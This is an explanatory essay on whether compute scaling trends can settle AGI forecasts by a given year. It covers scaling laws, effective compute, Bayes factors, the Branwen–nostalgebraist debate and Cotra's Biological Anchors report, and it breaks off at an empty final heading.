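# Will scaling trends settle how far AI will go by a given year?

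## What a scaling trend is and what would make evidence decisive

Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) have improved their systems largely by using more computing power. The term "scaling trend" loosely covers two patterns. The first is that the computing power behind the largest AI models has steadily multiplied several-fold each year. The second is that a model's performance improves fairly predictably as more computing power goes into it. Many forecasters combine the two to estimate when AI will match people at most intellectual work. They need both because the second pattern doesn't involve time, and they also need to decide what level of performance would count as matching people.

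Some forecasters also name a year by which the trends should show who was right. One example is Benjamin Todd's article *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, written for 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do almost all cognitive work at least as well as people. In the October 2026 version, Todd writes that "the moment of truth will be around 2028–2032", but also that "the evidence will never be decisive one way or another". These claims may be compatible, but only if we specify what the evidence is supposed to decide and how much of it would be enough.

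### Compute and where developers spend it

People in the field call computing power "compute". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than 100 independent experts, uses the word to mean chips together with the software and infrastructure that run them. Forecasters usually mean an amount of calculation, which they count in floating-point operations (FLOP). Each operation is one addition or multiplication.

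Training a language model takes about 6 FLOP multiplied by the number of parameters (adjustable numbers inside the model) and by the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. Chinchilla, a model DeepMind described in 2022, had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, so its training took about 6 × 10^23 FLOP. Numbers this large are easiest to compare in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. Todd's figures imply about 2 × 10^25 FLOP for OpenAI's GPT-4, which is one and a half orders of magnitude more than Chinchilla.

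Developers use compute at three stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict large amounts of text or other data. Later, in reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, the model attempts math or coding problems, a program checks the answers, and training strengthens whatever produced the correct ones. The last stage is inference, when the finished model runs for users. More compute can improve answers at this stage too, because the model can work longer on each question.

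The balance between these stages has shifted quickly. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) puts the reinforcement-learning compute for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a Chinese reasoning model, at 3.75% of its pretraining compute. It also reports that reinforcement-learning compute rose more than tenfold between OpenAI's o1 and o3 models. According to 80,000 Hours, reinforcement learning made up most of training compute by October 2026. So a forecaster who watches only pretraining may mistake a change in how companies divide their compute for a change in how fast AI improves.

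### The scaling laws of 2020 and 2022

A scaling law is a measured relationship between a model's prediction error and its size, data and compute. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues made the idea famous in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). They trained language models ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion and recorded the loss of each. At every point in a text, a language model gives each possible next token a probability. The loss is the average of minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, so a lower loss is better. A loss of 1.69, for instance, means that the model gave the right token a probability of about 18%, on a geometric average.

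With compute divided well between model size and data, the loss L fell as a power of the compute C:

L = (C₀ / C)^0.05

C₀ is a constant that depends on the text and how it is split into tokens. The exponent determines how fast the loss falls as compute grows. Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or 0.89, a reduction of about 11%. A hundred times the compute reduces it by about 21%. The loss therefore falls predictably but slowly, and a developer would need 2^20, or about a million, times the compute to halve it.

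Kaplan and colleagues also estimated where their scaling law had to fail. Nobody can predict text perfectly, so the error cannot fall to zero. Their recipe also added training data so slowly that two of their formulas contradicted each other beyond about 9 × 10^23 FLOP, give or take an order of magnitude. They conjectured that language models might reach their best possible performance near that point. If Todd's figures are right, GPT-4 used more than 20 times that much compute, and models kept improving.

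What gave way in the meantime was the recipe. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and found that developers were making their models too big and feeding them too little. Given ten times the compute, Kaplan and colleagues had advised a model 5.5 times larger and only 1.8 times as much data. Hoffmann and colleagues advised raising both equally, by about 3.2 times each. They traced part of the disagreement to a technical setting: the 2020 experiments used one learning-rate schedule for every run, which made short training runs look worse than they needed to be. Their formula is the one that most people now have in mind when they talk about scaling laws:

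L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the error that would remain for a perfect predictor, since text is partly unpredictable. A/N^a is the extra error from the model's limited size, and B/D^b is the extra error from its limited training. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted the curve to experiments and obtained E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28.

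DeepMind tested this with Chinchilla. Its earlier model, Gopher, had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, for which the formula gives a loss of 1.69 + 0.05 + 0.25, or 1.99. Chinchilla used about the same compute on a model a quarter of the size with more than four times the data, for which the formula gives 1.69 + 0.08 + 0.16, or 1.94. The difference is only about 0.05, but Chinchilla clearly beat Gopher on a wide range of tasks. It averaged 67.5% on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, more than seven points higher than Gopher.

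The floor E also changes how much ten times the compute lowers the loss. If Chinchilla had ten times the compute, with the increase split equally between model size and data, the formula predicts that its loss would fall from 1.94 to about 1.87. That is a fall of under 4%, where the simpler law of 2020 would give 11%. But the part of the loss that training can remove falls by 29%. All three percentages correctly describe "the scaling trend", so it is worth asking anyone who cites it which one they mean.

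Kaplan and colleagues found straight power laws over more than six orders of magnitude, but Hoffmann and colleagues noticed a slight bend, so projections from the smallest models differ from projections from larger ones. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) tested the 2022 formula on runs larger than those used to fit it, and found that its predictions got worse as the gap in compute widened. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats a scaling law as a local empirical model, with different slopes in different regimes. The laws are still useful, but a projection several orders of magnitude ahead rests on the uncertain assumption that the regime will not change.

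The formula also leaves out what a model can do, because L measures only its error in predicting text. Kaplan and colleagues left open whether a lower error brings new abilities.

Scaling laws for reinforcement learning are newer and have a different shape. Khatri and colleagues fitted an S-shaped curve to the pass rate, the share of a model's answers that are correct on held-out mathematics problems. The pass rate rises slowly at first, then quickly, and finally levels off at a ceiling. In one long run, a curve fitted to the first 50,000 hours of processor time correctly predicted the next 50,000. But the ceiling depended on the training method. Using more precise arithmetic in the model's final layer was enough to raise it from 52% to 61%. A plateau may therefore reflect the limit of one method and be weak evidence about reinforcement learning in general.

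Other researchers fit a straight line to the same kind of data, with the pass rate rising by a fixed amount each time compute grows by a given factor. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) compared the two and found that both fit almost perfectly. In mathematics, extrapolation was highly reliable only up to about twice the compute, and it was less reliable in coding and planning. Over the range measured so far, a curve that is about to level off can therefore look the same as a line that keeps climbing.

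### Effective compute

Compute alone understates progress, because researchers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less of it. Forecasters account for this with effective compute, which is the actual compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency since some base year. In round numbers from 80,000 Hours, training compute grows about 4-fold each year and efficiency about 3-fold, so effective compute grows about 12-fold.

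Over five years, the fourfold growth compounds to about 1,000 and the threefold growth to about 240. Multiplied together, they give roughly 250,000, close to Todd's estimate that by around 2028 a developer could train a model with 300,000 times the effective compute of GPT-4. He estimates that this increase would equal the one from GPT-2, which could barely stay on topic for a few paragraphs, to GPT-4.

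The figure for physical compute is more solid than the one for efficiency. Physical compute can be estimated from chips and spending. Todd attributes most of its growth to spending, which grew 2.5-fold a year, and the rest to better chips. Efficiency is inferred from changes in performance, and estimates of it vary. Small differences between these estimates compound into large ones. If efficiency doubled each year instead of tripling, the five-year gain would be about 33,000-fold, an eighth of the figure above.

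### What "decisive" could mean

Suppose two people disagree about whether AGI will arrive by some year, and next year brings a new result. How far should it move them? Statisticians have a standard measure, the Bayes factor, which is the probability of the result under one view divided by its probability under the other. Kass and Raftery (1995), in *Bayes Factors*, state the rule in one line:

posterior odds = Bayes factor × prior odds

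Prior odds are the odds someone gave before seeing the result, and posterior odds are the odds they should give afterwards. Under the rule, how far a result should shift the odds depends on how much better one view predicted it than the rival view did. People often miss this in arguments about AI. Even an impressive result that one view predicted well does not favour that view if the rival view predicted it equally well.

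If a result has a probability of 80% under an optimistic view and 60% under another view, observing it gives a Bayes factor of 80/60, or 1.33. Someone who began at 50% for each view would move to 57% for the optimistic one. If the probability under the other view had been only 4%, the factor would be 20, and the same person would move to 95%. In the first example, the probability that the result does not appear is 20% under the optimistic view and 40% under the other. Its absence would therefore lower belief in the optimistic view to 33%, a fall of 17 points, compared with a rise of 7 points if the result appears.

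Harold Jeffreys, who developed the method in the 1930s, gave names to ranges of the Bayes factor. StatLect's *Jeffreys' scale*, a reference page, reproduces his original grades. The last column below adds how each grade would change the belief of someone who started at even odds.

| Bayes factor | Jeffreys's grade | Belief afterwards, from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3.2 | Barely worth mentioning | 50% to 76% |
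| 3.2 to 10 | Substantial | 76% to 91% |
| 10 to 32 | Strong | 91% to 97% |
| 32 to 100 | Very strong | 97% to 99% |
| Above 100 | Decisive | Above 99% |

A factor of 20 is therefore strong but well short of decisive. The grades are conventions, and Kass and Raftery call them a rough description of scientific standards. They mention a proposal to require odds of 1,000 before forensic evidence alone could settle a criminal trial. Even decisive evidence doesn't guarantee agreement. A sceptic who began at 5% would move to 84% after a factor of 100, which still leaves room for argument.

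Kass and Raftery also note that the logarithm of the Bayes factor equals the difference between two prediction scores, where each side's score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. This lets us compare forecasts even if neither view is exactly true. Each side must give a probability in advance, so we can't score a forecaster who says only that progress will be "rapid".

Weak evidence could in principle add up. Sixteen independent results with a factor of 1.33 each would multiply to about 100. Ten would multiply to nearly 18, enough to move someone from 50% to 95%. New AI models come with scores on ten or more benchmarks (standard tests), so this might seem to happen at every major release.

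Models' scores on different benchmarks rise and fall together. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed 156 models on ten widely used benchmarks and found that one common factor accounted for 75% of the variation. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) put the share at 79.4% for a set of frontier models. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) put it at 90%, though from only 19 models and five benchmarks. Once a model has done well on a few of these tests, both sides would expect it to do well on the rest, so those further scores shift the odds very little.

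If ten benchmarks all correlate equally with one another, and one factor explains 75% of the variation, their average is about as informative as the average of 1.3 independent tests. Ten results that would raise someone's confidence in a view from 50% to 95% if they were independent would then raise it only to around 60%. This estimate is rough because the real figure depends on what each view predicts about each test.

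The common factor also doesn't explain every score, so new results can still add information on tests that depart from it. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* found almost no correlation (0.04) between one coding test and one test of hard general knowledge, although some of its comparisons use as few as five models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) found that a single number per model predicts benchmark scores well, but it also cites an analysis with a second dimension, on which Anthropic's Claude models stand out as strong at coding and weak at vision and mathematics.

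### Three questions that share a date

When someone says that the evidence will be in by 2030, they may be talking about whether a trend continues, whether it leads to AGI, or whether observers will agree that it has done so. These questions are easy to confuse.

Whether a trend continues is the easiest question to check. For example, Todd projects that a model will have been trained with 2 × 10^28 FLOP by the end of 2028, and by then we can see whether one has. Companies keep many of these numbers private, but outsiders can estimate them from chips, electricity and spending.

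That check may do little to answer the question of AGI. In Todd's own statement of the best case against AGI by 2030, AI becomes superhuman at clearly defined tasks, including much of mathematics and coding, but stays poor at long, ill-defined work, for which no program can verify the answers. Somebody who holds this view and somebody who expects AGI in 2029 can agree on the compute curves for the next two years, and on most benchmark curves. If both think a trend has about a 90% chance of continuing, its continuation has a Bayes factor of about 1. Only a break in the trend, or a result on the ill-defined tasks, would help decide between the two views.

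The definition of AGI also matters a great deal. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, lists eight definitions in use. Some compare AI with a typical worker, others with the best human experts. Others require a specific capability, such as automating AI research, or an effect on the world as large as that of the Industrial Revolution. One proposal replaces the threshold with a score across ten areas of human cognition, on which GPT-4 reached 27% and GPT-5 57%. Todd's definition, AI that does almost all cognitive tasks better than humans, sets a slightly higher bar than matching human performance.

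These choices move dates by decades. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median respondent gave a 50% chance of "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that outperform humans at every task, by 2047. For the full automation of labour, the median was 2116, 69 years later. Sarma and colleagues attribute the gap partly to full automation requiring deployment as well as capability, but they also list it as an effect of question wording. In early 2026, forecasters on the site Metaculus gave a date of about 2033, using criteria that are easier to meet than many definitions. Such forecasts show a disagreement about technology only if they are about the same event.

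A clear definition does not guarantee that observers will agree. Sarma and colleagues report that people who share a definition often reach very different conclusions, even when they have similar training, work in the same organisation and look at the same data. One reason is that AI can arrive in stages. A capability may first exist inside the company that built it, then spread into products, and only later show up in productivity or employment. When American factories electrified, productivity gains came two to four decades after the first adoption. Software spreads much faster (ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months), so the lag for AI may be far shorter. But an engineer and an economist could still both be right while dating the same event years apart.

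Benchmarks do not fully close this gap. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap", in which results on tests before release often overstate how useful a system is in practice. It also describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments, in which acting early risks ineffective or harmful policy, while waiting for conclusive evidence leaves societies exposed. Sarma and colleagues suggest deciding in advance which observations should change people's minds. For example, they argue that people who expect AGI to take a long time would have to revise their assumptions if AI completed software projects of several weeks on its own, or if it substantially automated more than half of AI research.

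## The 2020 essay on the scaling hypothesis and the forecast made against it

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, was tying AI forecasts to the price of computing in the 1970s, long before anyone had measured a scaling law. The writer Gwern Branwen revisited Moravec's dates in *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), which argued that simple neural networks might reach AGI mainly by being made larger. In *larger language models may disappoint you* (2021), the blogger nostalgebraist predicted that making models larger would bring little that was new. Both writers expected the scaling laws to hold, but they disagreed about how much new ability larger models would gain.

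### Moravec's dates

Moravec's best-known estimate starts from the retina, the sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), he estimated that the retina detects edges and movement at about a million points, ten times a second. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so a computer would need to run a billion instructions per second to match the retina. The brain is about 100,000 times as large, so matching it would take 100 trillion instructions per second. Because the price of computing was falling, he expected a $1,000 machine to reach that speed in the 2020s.

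The price mattered because Moravec thought nobody would use a supercomputer to do what a person could do for less. He also blamed cost for AI's slow start. Computers in general became 100,000 times more powerful between 1960 and 1990, but most AI researchers kept using machines that ran about a million instructions per second, because those were what they could afford. Branwen thought later events had confirmed Moravec's view. AlexNet, the image-recognition network usually credited with starting the deep-learning boom in 2012, ran on two $500 graphics cards.

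But in *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, a 1978 article, Moravec had thought that machines might equal people "perhaps by the next decade". Moravec (2004) explains in *Robot Predictions Evolution* that he changed his forecast for two reasons. His estimate of the brain's power rose from 1 trillion operations per second in the 1970s to 10 trillion in the 1980s and 100 trillion in the 1990s, and he gave up hoping that a government would fund AI on the scale of the Apollo programme. He settled on the target of 2020 to 2030 in the mid-1980s and kept it after that.

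The hardware forecast was about right. An Nvidia gaming card that sold for $1,600 in 2022 does roughly 80 trillion calculations per second. But a machine doing 100 trillion operations per second would need about 100 years to train GPT-3. Moravec had partly allowed for this by expecting factories to train robots' programs on computers perhaps 1,000 times more powerful than the robots' own. A computer like that could train GPT-3 in about five weeks. He was further off about money, because developers now spend far more on a single model than his $20 million supercomputers cost.

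Moravec's evidence that the hardware would be enough was thin. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, had about a thirtieth of the power that Moravec estimated for the brain. He thought it plausible that Kasparov's brain was about a thirtieth as efficient at chess as a machine built for it, and counted the chess result as support for his estimate. But he had no separate measurement of that efficiency, so almost any result would have fitted the estimate.

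### Branwen's case for scale

GPT-3, which OpenAI announced in May 2020, had 175 billion parameters, 117 times as many as GPT-2. Branwen had expected the benefits of size to start tapering off by about 100 billion parameters, but the loss kept falling much as the scaling laws predicted. GPT-3 could also pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt, although nobody had designed it to.

Branwen saw this as evidence for what he calls the strong scaling hypothesis. He argued that once developers have a network design that works at any size, they can keep enlarging it, and more sophisticated behaviour will emerge because such behaviour is the easiest way to do well on so many tasks at once. This hypothesis goes further than "The Bitter Lesson", a 2019 essay by the reinforcement-learning researcher Richard Sutton, which Branwen also invokes. Sutton argued from the history of chess, Go, speech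 recognition and computer vision that general methods that use more computing power eventually beat methods built on human expertise. He gave no dates and did not say that the methods of 2019 would be enough.

Branwen suggests why a larger network would do better than just memorise more. He thinks of a big network as containing a huge number of smaller models that compete to predict the data. For example, a small model that memorises sums does well early in training, because a table of examples is easier to learn than a method for adding. But GPT-3's training text contains far too many sums to memorise. As the table grows, a small model that can add eventually becomes the simpler way to predict the text, so training favours it. If the network or its training data is too small, training stops before that point.

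He also expected the last small reductions in error to matter most. In his illustrative figures, a model that knows only how often each letter occurs needs about 5 bits of information to predict a character, and one whose sentences are starting to make sense needs about 2. Later gains look tiny. For example, learning to match "he" or "she" to a person's name saves less than 0.02 bits per character, but any reader would notice the difference. Humans need about 0.7 bits, and the remaining gap between models and humans includes everything a model still gets wrong about cause and effect, or about which people in a story are dead.

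Branwen challenged sceptics to name the task and the number that would change their minds, but his own essay contains few of either. He estimated by eye from graphs that models would solve many tests by ten trillion parameters, including WinoGrande, a set of common-sense puzzles about what a pronoun refers to. He calculated that 1,000 times GPT-3's compute would reduce its loss from 1.73 to 1.24, but wrote that he didn't know what abilities a further drop in loss would bring.

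The essay comes closest to dating human-level AI in a footnote. Branwen guessed that GPT-3's error at predicting text was about twice a person's, and calculated that closing the gap would take 2.2 million times as much compute as GPT-3 used. If compute kept doubling every 3.4 months, that would happen in 2027, though he thought this result was a good reason to doubt that it would. Using falling costs instead, he estimated that the training would become affordable, at about $1 billion, only in 2038. Compute has actually grown about fourfold a year, a rate that would reach the required amount near the end of 2030. All three dates deserve little weight because they depend on his guess about human error.

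He left the 2020s as an open question: "sigmoid or singularity?" He was asking whether progress would level off in an S-shaped curve (a sigmoid) or keep accelerating.

### Nostalgebraist's reply to the enthusiasts

Nostalgebraist accepted more of this than his title suggests. He rebuilt the enthusiasts' argument as four claims and agreed with the first three.

1. More compute and data will keep lowering the loss, without any new ideas.
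2. The loss could keep falling until only the true randomness of text is left.
3. A model that predicted text that well would have a large share of all human abilities. It could write a textbook on advanced mathematics, for example, or play every part in a debate among leading economists.
4. Each affordable increase in scale makes models smarter by enough to matter.

The first claim has held up, although developers had to change the balance between model size and data in 2022. The second is still untested. Nostalgebraist planned a section on one way it could fail, based on an idea from Utkarsh Sharma and Jared Kaplan. The patterns in text might be shaped like a pancake, broad in a few dimensions and very thin in many others. A model would learn the broad patterns at a steady rate and then slow down, perhaps just before the patterns that matter most for AGI. The third claim is plausible but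 can't be used to predict a date, because perfect prediction might take a billion times more compute than anyone will ever have.

The argument depends on the fourth claim, and the main evidence for that claim was that GPT-3 seemed smarter than GPT-2. Nostalgebraist thought that people had not measured this properly. They tested GPT-3 with prompts, but a language model learns to continue text, which often means imitating people who are wrong. A poor answer may show only that the model failed to infer the task from the prompt. Larger models are better at inferring the task, and the score alone may not show how much of their gain comes from that.

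He had two good examples. After researchers trained BERT-Large, a model 500 times smaller than GPT-3, on examples of each task, it did about as well as GPT-3 on most of the tasks where OpenAI compared them. In the second example, a pseudonymous researcher called janus found that many of GPT-3's failures at translating French came from not attempting a translation. In a comment under the post, janus added that GPT-3 correctly sorted 28% of five-number lists when given a description in plain English, 50% after ten worked examples, and 76% with no examples when the prompt looked like Python documentation.

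These results show that the tests of 2020 were poor, but a poor test can hide a large improvement as well as exaggerate a small one. Nostalgebraist made this point about the comparison with BERT, saying that either GPT-3 was far smarter than its scores showed or the extra size had achieved very little. He took the second view and forecast that larger models would be "highly impactful, but banal". They would automate routine work with language, but they would not be smart in any way that GPT-3, or even GPT-2, was not. They would get better at producing text that sounded like abstract reasoning, with little result.

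### Do new abilities appear suddenly?

Nostalgebraist also theorized that models improve gradually at everything in the text they train on. A model's loss is highest on the words it predicts worst, so training focuses on its greatest weaknesses. He therefore expected a model that seems to understand something 10% of the time to understand it 11% of the time next, and almost never to go straight from failure to success. The only exception he knew of was GPT-3's arithmetic.

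Other researchers soon reported many more exceptions. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, collected tasks on which small models scored no better than chance and larger ones suddenly did much better. *Against LLM reductionism* also argues that models gain some abilities suddenly with scale, and cites a version of Google's PaLM that solved about 50% of the competition mathematics problems in the MATH test. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that most of the jumps came from how the tasks were scored. If a sum counts as correct only when every digit is right, a model can improve for a long time before its score rises. When they gave partial credit for digits, GPT-3's arithmetic improved smoothly.

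Janus had already explained how both descriptions could be true. Suppose a task takes 100 steps and any mistake ruins it.

| Steps the model gets right | Tasks it completes |
|---|---|
| 90% | 0.003% |
| 99% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 90% |

The error per step falls steadily, tenfold from each row to the next, but someone who records only completed tasks sees a useless model become a reliable one within two rows. Nostalgebraist replied that he had not thought of this argument and that it might explain the arithmetic. He still maintained that apparent jumps in ability were almost always artefacts of measurement.

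He was probably right that improvement is steady, but that does not justify his forecast of banal results. If a model goes from completing almost none of its tasks to completing most of them, its users can do something new with it, even if its error per step fell smoothly. His evidence mainly supported the claim of steady improvement.

The same arithmetic makes it hard to forecast abilities from loss, because a forecaster would need to know how many steps a task takes, how often the model fails at each one and whether it can recover from a mistake. *Retrospective on 'GPT-4 Predictions' After the Release of GPT-4* reports a forecast made without that information. The forecaster estimated GPT-4's loss before the model came out and used the estimate to predict a score of 79.4% on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam on which the record was 75.2%. OpenAI reported 86.4%, a gain of about eleven points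 where the forecaster had expected about four, even though MMLU questions are short and easy to mark.

### How the forecasts turned out

Nostalgebraist wrote the post in July 2021 and released it unfinished that November, with notes saying that he no longer fully endorsed all of it. He had written that no one knew what GPT-3 was really capable of. He then learned of a testing method from March 2021 that brought GPT models about level with BERT models of similar size on a standard set of language tasks, though he knew of no such results for models as large as GPT-3. He also noted early results from BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, in which performance improved smoothly on some tasks and jumped at around 100 billion parameters on others. These corrections weakened his argument for gradual improvement, but he still thought that scale mostly made existing abilities more reliable. Shortly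 before GPT-4 came out, he published another post, *gpt-4 prediction: it won't be very useful*. He declined to give numbers in it because he thought nobody could do so in an informed way.

Branwen returned to the subject in May 2022 with *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, where he wrote that "the curves have not bent" and made a long list of forecasts for 2023 and 2024. He later added notes grading many of them. He turned out to be better at forecasting the technology than at forecasting what the companies building it would do. He calls his most important mistake the prediction that large companies would be too afraid of bad publicity to let the public use their models directly. OpenAI released ChatGPT six months later, and its rivals rushed to follow. He had made a similar mistake in 2020, when he thought it unlikely that many organisations would change course because of GPT-3, let alone start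 an arms race. By 2022 he was describing how Google and DeepMind had made scaling a priority.

The table gives the main forecasts by both writers and how precise they were.

| Forecast | Precise enough to fail? | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Branwen, 2020: WinoGrande falls by ten trillion parameters | Partly. He gave a size but no score | GPT-4 scored 87.5%. People score about 94% |
| Branwen, 2020: few organisations change course | Mostly | Wrong by 2022 |
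| Nostalgebraist, 2021: larger models are not smart in any new way | Only in extreme cases. He named no test | Wrong by 2026 |
| Nostalgebraist, before GPT-4: it won't be very useful | No. He gave no measure of usefulness | Hard to defend, given how many people used it |
| Branwen, 2022: large companies keep their models away from the public | Yes | Wrong within a year |
| Branwen, 2022: PaLM stays the largest model that uses all its parameters for every token | Yes | Probably right |

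How well the WinoGrande forecast did depends on what score counts as a "fall", which Branwen did not specify. Erdil (2024), in *Frontier language models have become much smaller*, puts GPT-4 at 1.8 trillion parameters. By that estimate, it got most of the way to human performance at less than a fifth of the size Branwen had allowed. He was too cautious if a score above 85% counts. If a model has to match people, GPT-4 had not done it, and by the time later models came close, developers had stopped making models bigger in the way he assumed.

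Nostalgebraist's forecast about reasoning was even vaguer, but progress was large enough to settle it. By 2026 language models were proving theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. Nobody could reasonably call that a tidier version of what GPT-2 did, or say that little had come of it. He was right that GPT-4 would still contradict itself, only less often than GPT-3, but Branwen would probably have agreed. Both also expected loss to keep falling, so its continued fall doesn't help decide between them.

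Some of Branwen's other 2022 forecasts have held up less well. He expected that images designed to fool vision models would stop working on the largest ones, but later noted that this remained unproven because researchers had moved on. He also expected models to keep learning while in use, which by his own account developers have not put into practice. He listed mathematics as a possible surprise. He warned that most of what his readers were imagining would happen within 10 to 20 years but not within two, with delays often caused by something as dull as a key employee leaving. That is a sensible warning for anyone who expects a forecast to come true by a particular year.

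### How much credit belongs to scale

The models that settled the argument about reasoning differed from GPT-3 in more than size. GPT-4 comes closest to a fair test, since it used roughly 65 times GPT-3's compute and appeared before developers began training models to reason at length. Its results already counted against nostalgebraist. After GPT-4, leading models shrank, by about a factor of ten according to Erdil, but kept improving. This does not refute the idea that scale matters, because total compute kept growing, but parameter counts, which Branwen used in his WinoGrande forecast, stopped being a good guide to ability.

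The larger change was reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, which produced the "reasoning models" that work through a problem in writing before they answer. *LLMs Look Increasingly Like General Reasoners* is by a writer who had doubted that language models were capable of general reasoning but changed his mind after OpenAI released o1-preview, an early reasoning model. He concluded that everyone should now expect language models to scale "straight to AGI". That gives scale too much credit, because o1-preview's advance came largely from a new kind of training.

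Neither writer described that training in advance, though both came close. In 2020 Branwen imagined an enormous pretrained model at the core of a reinforcement-learning agent that practised thousands of tasks, including coding, and in October 2025 he added the note "Roughly, yes." In 2022 he suggested having a model invent hard questions and then training it on the answers it gave most often. The later method is similar, but it uses a program to check the answers instead of a majority vote.

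Nostalgebraist instead asked what language models lacked. He described his own thinking as a game between a "babbler", which produces plausible arguments much as GPT does, and a "critic", which throws most of them out. GPT-3 had no critic, so once it had written a mistake, it treated the mistake as part of the text and carried on. He doubted that a language model would develop a critic internally, and suspected that the model would have to be one part of a larger system. He was right that a critic was missing, but adding one proved easier than he expected, because reasoning models write down their attempts and can then check and abandon them.

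The further training also took surprisingly little compute at first, under 4% of the pretraining total for DeepSeek's R1-Zero. So little training could hardly have taught the model mathematics from scratch, so most of what it needed was probably there already. This supports Branwen's belief that pretraining on enough text produces abilities that nobody has yet learned to draw out, and nostalgebraist's complaint that prompting reveals much less than a model can do. That complaint was a good reason not to predict that larger models would disappoint.

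## The Biological Anchors report and its forecast from the computation of the brain

Branwen put his dates for human-level AI in a footnote and doubted them. In the same year, Ajeya Cotra built a detailed model to produce such dates in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), usually called Bio Anchors. Cotra was an analyst at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funded research on the risks of AI. Like Moravec, she started from the computing power of the brain, but she asked how much compute it would take to train a human-level machine, while he had mainly asked how much it would take to run one.

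Transformative AI (TAI) is AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Cotra estimated how much compute developers would need to train such an AI with the methods of 2020. She then estimated when they could afford that much, given cheaper chips, larger budgets and better algorithms. The blogger Scott Alexander, in his 2022 review *Biological Anchors*, summarised her result as a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

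### How much calculation it takes to make a brain

The human brain is the only known example of general intelligence, so Cotra asked how much computation it took to produce it, an amount that depends on where the count starts.

Cotra estimated that the brain does about 10^15 FLOP per second. In the first 32 years of life, or a billion seconds, it does about 10^24 FLOP, only about three times what OpenAI used to train GPT-3. She thought training a model would take far more, partly because models need many more examples than people do, and partly because evolution may give babies a head start. She multiplied the figure by 1,000 and still gave this "lifetime anchor" a weight of only 5%. She argued that if so little compute were enough, some company would probably have paid for it already.

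Cotra estimated that animals have done about 10^41 FLOP in total since the first ones with neurons evolved. She assumed that about 10^21 animals were alive at any time, that each did 10,000 FLOP per second (her rough figure for a nematode worm), and that this period of evolution lasted 10^16 seconds.

She put 65% of her weight on three anchors that borrow only the brain's speed. They assume that a transformative model would run on about ten times as much compute as the brain, and that it would learn much as the neural networks of 2020 did. In simplified form, the calculation is:

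training compute = F × H × N

F is the compute the model uses in one "subjective second", the time in which it takes in as much data as a person does in a second. Cotra's central figure was 10^16 FLOP. N is the number of examples the model needs, which rises with its number of parameters. H is the "effective horizon", the amount of data needed to tell whether a small change to the model made it better or worse. It is roughly the length of each example in subjective seconds. The effect of a change is clear almost at once when a model is trained to predict the next word, but may take months to show when the model is learning how to pick up new skills over several months.

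Cotra called H her biggest source of uncertainty. She considered values from one second to about 32 years and split them into short, medium and long horizons. The middle of the medium range is about 3 × 10^4 seconds, or roughly nine hours. With about 10^14 examples, the formula gives 10^16 × 3 × 10^4 × 10^14, or 3 × 10^34 FLOP. Using the short or long range instead changes the result by a factor of 1,000 or more.

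The remaining anchor sets the model's number of parameters to the number of bytes in the human genome, 750 million. A model that small needs far fewer examples, but the anchor assumes that each example lasts years.

| Anchor | Median compute needed with 2020 methods (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | 10^28 | 5% |
| Short horizon (up to 17 minutes) | 10^31 | 20% |
| Genome | 3 × 10^33 | 10% |
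| Medium horizon (17 minutes to 12 days) | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Long horizon (12 days to 32 years) | 10^38 | 15% |
| Evolution | 10^41 | 10% |
| More than any anchor | No estimate | 10% |

The lifetime figure is above 10^27 because Cotra removed or discounted amounts of compute that companies could already afford. She set the weights by her own judgement and said other people's intuitions might differ. For the last row, she assumed that transformative AI would not arrive this century.

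### When developers could afford it

Cotra extrapolated trends in price, spending and algorithms to get from compute to dates. According to a 2022 summary by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, she assumed that the price of compute would halve about every 2.5 years, spending on the largest training run would double every two years after 2025, and better algorithms would halve the compute required every two to three years. Together, these trends make effective compute grow about 2.5-fold a year. She also capped each trend, limiting spending, for example, to 1% of the GDP of the world's largest economy.

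Cotra expected the most expensive training run to cost $1 billion by 2025. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* compares her assumptions with forecasts made in a 2022 tournament by superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting contests. Their median for 2024 was $35 million. Epoch AI later estimated that OpenAI spent about $400 million on training GPT-4.5, which came out in early 2025. Cotra's forecast was too high by a factor of 2.5, while the superforecasters' median was too low by a factor of more than ten. This is evidence in her favour, because she made the forecast in advance and well-qualified people disagreed with it.

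### What the forecast got wrong

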